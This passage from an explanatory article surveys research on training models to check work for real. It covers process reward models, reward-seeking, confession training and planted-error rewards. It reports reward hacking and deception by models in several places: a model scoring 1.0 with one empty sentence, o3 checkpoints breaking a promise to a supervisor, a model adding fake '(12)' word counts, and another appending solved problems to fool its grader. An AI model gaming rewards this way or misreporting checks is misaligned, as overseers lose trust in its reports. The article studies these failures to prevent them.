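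Training against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B failed differently. The score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model answered with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM checks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score of any step, so a sentence without any mathematics had no error to lower its reward. Multiplying the step scores instead would have given the same result, because both rules favour solutions with fewer steps. Requiring a final answer would block this particular exploit.

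Neither run included a count of phrases about checking, but in the test by Shihab and colleagues, inserting steps that restated or verified earlier work often raised a PRM's average step score. A model trained on such an average could plausibly learn to insert these steps itself.

The experiment also favored gaming unusually strongly, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost never solves AIME problems, so there were hardly any right solutions to reinforce. On easier problems, training would reinforce right solutions as well as tricks, and accuracy might rise for a while. Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger model against a weak judge without a critic, though its accuracy later fell.

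### Where "wait" comes from

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent in its output. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to re-examine its work. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation by measuring how often open models wrote "wait" at successive stages of training. They classed a model as using the word if it appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

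| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning directly on a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning transcripts, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

A base model is one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. In the 18 runs that started from base models without the word "wait", accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its low starting score was partly due to the prompt format. Similar openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't replace "wait".

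Models therefore seem to learn to write "wait" mainly by imitation. In OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the word's frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage whose data included reasoning transcripts.

Whether reinforcement learning then makes the word more or less frequent depends on the recipe. OLMo 3's developers used one that raised the rate from about 5 to about 13. Kou and colleagues started from the same base model with their own version of GRPO, and after 400 steps the rate had fallen to 81% of its original level.

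They also planted the habit by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of training with an outcome reward, it didn't write the word once in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also vanished under a much higher length limit, so the limit was not the cause. It may have vanished because attempts without it were right more often. But training also cut the use of "Next", a neutral planted word, by 88%, so part of the decline in "Wait" probably had nothing to do with checking.

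A word that a model learned by imitation can still acquire a function. To test this, Kou and colleagues gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 the start of a solution, either correct or with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| OLMo 3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
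| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The word "wait" was more strongly connected with errors after training, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would lose this connection as it became more common. Its presence multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.4 before training and by about 2.9 afterwards. Its absence reduced the odds by about a third before training and by about two thirds afterwards. False alarms also increased, and one solution from late in training contains the word 36 times, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

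This is some of the better evidence that an outcome reward can improve a check, but it covers only one training run and simple arithmetic errors, and a model can notice an error without fixing it. Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved first answers much more than it improved the correction of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning left the alarm nearly unchanged in OLMo models already fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts.

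Developers who want to reward real revision can't safely rely on a model judge to count it. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from OLMo 3. By the experts' labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over training. By one model judge's labels, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the judge counted revisions in the early text where the experts found almost none. A second judge's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did. If a developer had used the first judge's labels as a reward, much of the reward would have gone to text that only looked like revision.

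### Learning what the grader wants

A model can exploit a reward through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. A more flexible model could work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Such a model would have reason to test its work carefully if it believed that hidden tests decided its reward, but if it believed that the grader would only read its report, it would only need to make the report convincing.

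In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. They taught each copy about a conflict because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that its users wanted the same thing.

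In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish a coding task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it break the promise less often.

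The researchers also used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the four checkpoints sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

Reward-seeking may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on OLMo 3 during a training course, comparing versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One small replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that training on verifiable answers doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

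One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

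Variety in training tasks could matter because it reduces how often a narrow trick can be practiced. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be practiced about 1,000 times if the attempts cover 10 kinds, but only about 10 times if they cover 1,000 kinds. A strategy that works on every task can be practiced 10,000 times in either case.

Real checking also helps with many kinds of task, so by this reasoning varied training should favour it too, if graders usually notice wrong answers. If graders mostly respond to appearances, varied training would favour looking careful. The prediction is about which strategies spread, so it doesn't imply that varied training makes checks less genuine.

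Højmark and colleagues didn't measure checking either, but they cite Anthropic's report that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it, which is close to the behaviour in question. Their method could test for that behaviour directly by teaching one copy of a coding model that the grader reads only the final report, and another that the grader reruns every test. If the first copy ran fewer tests than the second but claimed just as often that they had passed, its claims would depend on what it expected the grader to see.

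### Claims that raters cannot verify

In preference training, human raters choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model on the reward model's scores. Raters often can't see whether a claimed check took place, so this training plausibly rewards confident claims of having checked, though there is little direct evidence that it does.

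*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* claims that standard preference training leads models to mislead people. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes the paper's evidence and reports a failed replication in the one setting it re-examined. In the paper's programming experiment, the reward came from running the two easiest tests for each problem, so anything the model learned there came from a weak automatic check rather than from people's preferences.

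If raters did favour such claims, even slightly, training could amplify the preference a great deal. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' rewards. Suppose that raters see two identical answers, except that one ends with a claim to have checked the work, and that they choose that one 60% of the time. The claim is then worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. As with PRM scores, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of making the claim by exp(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, that is a factor of nearly 60, so a claim that originally accompanied 1% of answers would accompany more than a third.

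The 60% is invented, but the real figure would be easy to measure by showing people such pairs, some of them with a log of what the model had run. If the preference for unsupported claims disappeared when raters could see the log, the problem would be that raters normally lack that information. If the preference persisted, a reward model trained on their choices would still learn to reward unsupported claims.

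## Training methods that reward finding real errors

Developers can avoid rewarding empty claims of checking by training models on work that contains known errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), for example, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code in which people had planted bugs.

### A price for false alarms

A reward for caught errors alone would teach a model to object to everything, so it also has to charge for false alarms. Suppose that developers plant an error in 20% of items. The model earns 1 for objecting to a flawed item, pays a charge for objecting to a sound one, and gets nothing for approving. Its average reward is

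0.2 × catch rate − 0.8 × charge × false-reject rate

| Checker | Charge of 0.1 | Charge of 0.25 | Charge of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always objects | 0.120 | 0 | −3.00 |
| Catches 60% of errors, rejects 5% of sound items | 0.116 | 0.110 | −0.04 |
| Catches 30% of errors, rejects 20% of sound items | 0.044 | 0.020 | −0.58 |

With a penalty of 0.25 for each false rejection, real checking scores higher than always approving or always objecting. The formula reduces to 0.2 × (catch rate − false-reject rate), so a performative check, which rejects flawed and sound work equally often, scores zero. Any check that rejects flawed work more often than sound work scores above zero. If the penalty is too low, objecting to everything narrowly beats the good checker. If it is too high, the good checker would do better to approve everything. The balanced penalty is f/(1 − f),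 where f is the share of items with a planted error.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models with a similar reward in *Honesty Is a Race*. The models read short Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. Approving a function earned b whether or not it was correct. Calling it buggy earned r if the model supplied an input that exposed the bug, and nothing otherwise. On a buggy function, an objection therefore earns p·r on average, where p is the model's success rate at finding such inputs, so approving earns more whenever p·r is less than b. One model started with a p of 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b for objecting to earn as much as approving.

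Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the safe option was "I don't know". No run with p·r/b above 1 collapsed into nearly always choosing the safe option. Many runs below 1 did, though some just under it recovered because training raised p in time. To test that explanation, they replaced the check on each objection with a lottery that gave the reward at random, at the model's original success rate. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, compared with two of the nine matching runs with real checks.

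Paying too much for objections also did harm. With p·r/b at 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2 they stayed close to their original levels. (Each figure comes from a single run.)

The collapsed models still had the information to tell true conclusions from false ones, but they gave the verdict that earned reward. In one set of logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training still ranked a true conclusion above a false one 92–99% of the time after training.

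Some rewards for checking code do more than others to discourage a model from giving the same verdict every time. The reward in *SWE-Critix* (2026) is +1 when a model's verdict on a coding agent's work matches the test results and −1 otherwise. If 80% of the work passes its tests, a model that always approves averages 0.6. A model that does check the work, but only well enough to approve 80% of the passing work and reject 30% of the failing work, averages 0.4. *ExecCritic* (2026) avoids this problem by rewarding a model for the tests it writes. A test gets no reward unless it fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed code, and it gets more the better it separates correct repairs from incorrect ones.

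### Comparing steps in the same context

Agrawal and colleagues, who partly blame the leniency of PRMs on training with one step at a time, propose an alternative called PRISM. It trains a PRM to compare a right and a wrong next step that follow the same earlier steps. If the two steps get scores r₊ and r₋, the loss is

−ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₊ − r₋))) )

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the right step leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Giving every step the same high score works fairly well on ordinary labels, but here it leaves the loss at 0.69.

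The human labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and presented it too early, as a wrong next step. For a quadratic equation, this might mean stating the root before doing the algebra. Such steps are hard to reject because they are relevant and may be true. Adding these steps brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training then moved from easy pairs to harder ones.

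| Training of the PRM | Flawed steps passed | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B, as released | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary loss with added examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Comparison loss on 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

These PRMBench results suggest that the comparison loss and the added examples work much better together than separately. A pass from PRISM multiplies the odds that a step is sound by about 1.9, up from 1.4. Its rejections are now weaker evidence of an error, because it rejects three times as many sound steps. A stricter pass mark would have similar effects, but when Agrawal and colleagues varied the pass mark, PRISM still had a better trade-off between passing flawed steps and rejecting sound ones.

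PRISM also improved best-of-N selection, as the theorem on false accepts would predict. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PRISM as the reward, instead of the original PRM, raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 31.2% to 42.5% but slightly lowered it on two of the six benchmarks. This comparison doesn't show that PRISM would prevent the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues found when they trained a model on PRM scores.

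Some of PRISM's design choices may have weaknesses. The training discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, which are the clearest cases of overrating. Treating an early step as wrong could also teach the PRM to reject legitimate shortcuts, and a model trained on its scores might then get higher scores by spelling out routine steps.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) creates wrong steps in a more controlled way. Suppose anyone with a ticket may enter, anyone who may enter gets a stamp, and anyone who may not enter waits outside. Ana has a ticket. A correct chain concludes that Ana may enter and then that she gets a stamp. A corrupted chain concludes that Ana may not enter and therefore waits outside. Only the first conclusion in the corrupted chain is a mistake, because the second follows from it.

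The system builds a correct chain of reasoning with a symbolic prover, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given premises. It corrupts one step, confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and recalculates the later steps so that they don't reveal the planted error by contradicting it. It then translates both chains into ordinary language with the same names and background.

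PRMs trained on these chains were better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems. Average scores rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with a Qwen model. The best PRMs trained on other data reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the advantage was small. The errors come from fixed templates, so a PRM could learn to recognise those templates without learning to follow an argument in general.

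### Paying for accurate criticism

A checker can reach the right verdict for false reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a verifier for mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier listed the problems it found and gave its own score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score. A verifier that scored a flawed proof correctly could earn full reward even if it had invented every problem on its list.

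The researchers then trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems the verifier listed existed and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. This is encouraging, but the meta-verifier's ratings were both part of the reward and the measure of improvement, so some of the increase may come from reports that fit the meta-verifier's quirks.

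They also trained a solver to assess its own proofs. Before that training, a solver asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward, for responses in the required format, was

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the solver's own score, and m rates the solver's written assessment. If accurate assessments get an m of 1, the rewards are:

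| Verifier's view of the proof | Solver's view | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Complete | At most 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

When the verifier is right, the solver earns more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the most for repairing it. But if the solver reports a fatal flaw that the verifier has missed, its reward falls from 1 to 0.76. Training therefore discourages the solver from reporting errors that the verifier misses. The two are also likely to miss the same errors, because the solver starts from a copy of the verifier. On easy problems, the solver loses little reward by always claiming success. If 90% of its proofs are complete, it can still earn 0.216 of the 0.24 available for self-assessment.

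The trained solver could use its own criticism. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs improved over repeated rounds of review and revision, and the proofs it rated highest were better than average. The verifier marked these proofs, but human experts marked the system's best proofs for the 2025 Olympiad and found that it had solved five of the six problems. The main experiments don't include a solver trained without the self-assessment reward, so they don't show how much that reward contributed.

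Expert labels are expensive, so *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a model's votes. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

A 14-billion-parameter process reward model scored 67.5 on ProcessBench when trained on the votes and 66.4 when trained on labels from a verifier that could see the right answers. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answers misled the verifier, which tended to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. Voting removes random errors, but if the model makes the same mistake in most of its 16 attempts, that mistake becomes a label.

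A model trained with rewards from a version of the PRM that wrote out its reasons averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the answer key. On each of the two AIME exams, the difference was equivalent to one problem. Training with a version of the PRM that judged the steps without giving reasons reached 44.1%, so the written reasons seem to have made the reward more accurate.

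The model being trained found ways to exploit even this PRM. Without strict format rules, it learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the PRM graded that one. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under another reward formula, it put the whole solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues closed these loopholes with format rules and penalties, but they had to notice each one first.

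### Right answers with sound reasoning

Outcome rewards also reinforce right answers reached by wrong reasoning. For instance, a circle of radius 2 has an area of 4π, and someone who mistakenly uses the formula for the circumference also gets 4π. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts examine models' responses to 2,500 science and mathematics questions, and 17% of the responses had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

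Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the answer matches the key and a model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rates the derivation as sound. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.7% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.1% when the same judge assessed only the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 47.1% and 43.2%. The larger model improved on six of the benchmarks but fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop.

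The judge detected only 45.9% of the flawed derivations with right answers in the researchers' benchmark. The benchmark included only responses on which the same model had given inconsistent verdicts, so the judge's detection rate on ordinary responses could be quite different. A judge that misses half of the flawed derivations can still help if it accepts most of the sound ones, because sound derivations then earn the reward more often than flawed ones.

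A model could still learn to write derivations that only look sound. But even a persuasive derivation gets no reward if the answer is wrong, so the model gains less from fooling this judge than from fooling a PRM that supplies the whole reward.

### Less checking once the answer is settled

Rewarding real checks also means giving less credit to idle ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, do this with a method called SPAE. After each step in a chain of thought, they prompt the model for a final answer and measure its confidence C and the probability A that it gives to the correct answer. They combine the two into a "potential":

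1.5 × A × C + 0.5 × A − C

The potential is 1 when the model is certain and right, −1 when it is certain and wrong, and close to 0 early on, when both A and C are low.

SPAE starts with the usual outcome credit, then adds credit for steps that raise the potential and subtracts credit for steps that lower it. A check therefore gains a lot of credit if it corrects a confident mistake and loses a lot if it spoils a right answer. Once the potential has passed 0.9, later steps also get less of the credit for a right final answer. Their share falls to 68% after one step past that threshold and approaches 50% after several.

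Wu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On two years of AIME problems, training reduced checking after the answer was settled by 59%, from 1,511 to 614 tokens per correct response. Among responses with a wrong final answer, the share that had settled on the right one earlier fell from 8.1% to 2.65%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved some of this reduction, as it lowered the figures to 1,313 tokens and 6.3%. SPAE was also more accurate, at 51.1% compared with 48.7%. By a rough calculation, changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounts for about 2 of those 2.4 percentage points.

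Removing the method's reduced credit for late steps made responses 10% longer on average but hardly changed accuracy over six benchmarks (64.0% compared with 63.9%). Removing the credit for progress lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Cutting text indiscriminately can also lower accuracy. LC-R1, which other researchers had trained to be brief, wrote only 299 tokens of late checking, but its AIME accuracy was 42.0%, down from 46.0% before training.

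SPAE is hard to game because its signals come from the answer key and the model's own probabilities. A more likely problem is that the model learns to stop checking whenever it is confident. In training, the answer key ensures that late steps lose credit only after the model has reached the right answer. In use, the model has only its confidence to go by, so it may stop just as quickly when it is confident but wrong. Wu and colleagues counted checking tokens only in responses that ended with the right answer, so their figures can't rule this out. Planting errors in the earlier reasoning and measuring how many the model corrects before and after training would show whether this happens.

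### Honest reports of what was checked

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training a model to admit in a separate output that it skipped a check. After answering, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it complied with each one, and notes anything uncertain. Another model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn more by confessing.

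*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model will usually find it easier to tell the confession judge the truth than to fool it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of success, but a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, and a judge can easily confirm that. Honesty has the higher expected reward if such an admission convinces the judge more than half of the time. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between p·r and b.

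OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write sentences with a set number of words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which looks like evidence of counting. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers. But the model confessed to a growing share of them, eventually nearly 100%, even though the same weak judge scored its confessions.

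Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those cases.

Most missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training can therefore expose an agent that reports tests it never ran, but it would do little about the agent whose leap-year tests shared its wrong rule, because that agent doesn't know the rule is wrong. Barak and colleagues add that a model may give honest answers only to the questions people think to ask. Anyone requesting a confession about checking would need to ask which version the model tested, what the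 tests covered and whether it changed anything afterwards.

Barak and colleagues found that, with a newer version of the training, the model more often named the specific instruction it had broken, where it had previously reported only that it was unsure. This could reflect greater honesty or a more thorough search for its own failures, either of which would be useful in a check.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of them. These models hadn't been through confession training, but the result is a reason to penalize false confessions as well as false alarms.

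Later work tries other ways to get honest reports. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest reporter in a small set of added weights that are inactive while the main model works, so the training can't change the main model's behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards explanations that name the factors that influenced an answer and leave out the others. The benefit extended to unfamiliar data, but the explanations became shorter and may omit context that a human overseer needs. A similar method could reward a model for reporting that a check mattered, but only when removing the check would have changed the answer.

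### Work without an answer key

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people or programs can usually settle whether an objection is right. There are also some gains outside mathematics. PRISM improved the selection of programs on a coding benchmark, and on graduate-level science questions Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% with the process check and 37.2% without it. SPAE beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only about one percentage point on the same set of science questions. All of these tests have known answers, and better results on them don't establish that the models catch more errors.

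Voting can produce labels without an answer key, but only if the individual verdicts are right more often than wrong. That condition may not hold for judging research proposals, where Baig and colleagues found that most models performed close to chance.

Planted errors are more promising, because a developer can put a wrong date into a legal memo without knowing whether the rest is sound. Rewarding caught errors works as before, but penalizing false alarms becomes unfair. If 10% of the unedited memos contain real flaws that nobody has noticed, a checker that finds one is penalized as if it had raised a false alarm. Over time, it learns to report only the kinds of error that developers plant.

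One solution is to have a person or another model check each objection and penalize only the unfounded ones. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and in their last two rounds of training, models labelled new proofs by checking reported flaws without human help. Checking objections may be harder in fields where experts disagree, though experts would probably agree more often on whether a specific flaw exists than on which of two proposals is better.

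It would still be unclear whether a model trained on planted errors could find other kinds. People who practised on planted targets mostly got better at finding similar ones, and the same may be true of models. When Chi and Wang tested their logic-trained Llama PRM on natural errors in mathematics, its ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to 19.2, but Rahman and colleagues' PRM, which had trained on mathematics, scored 67.5.
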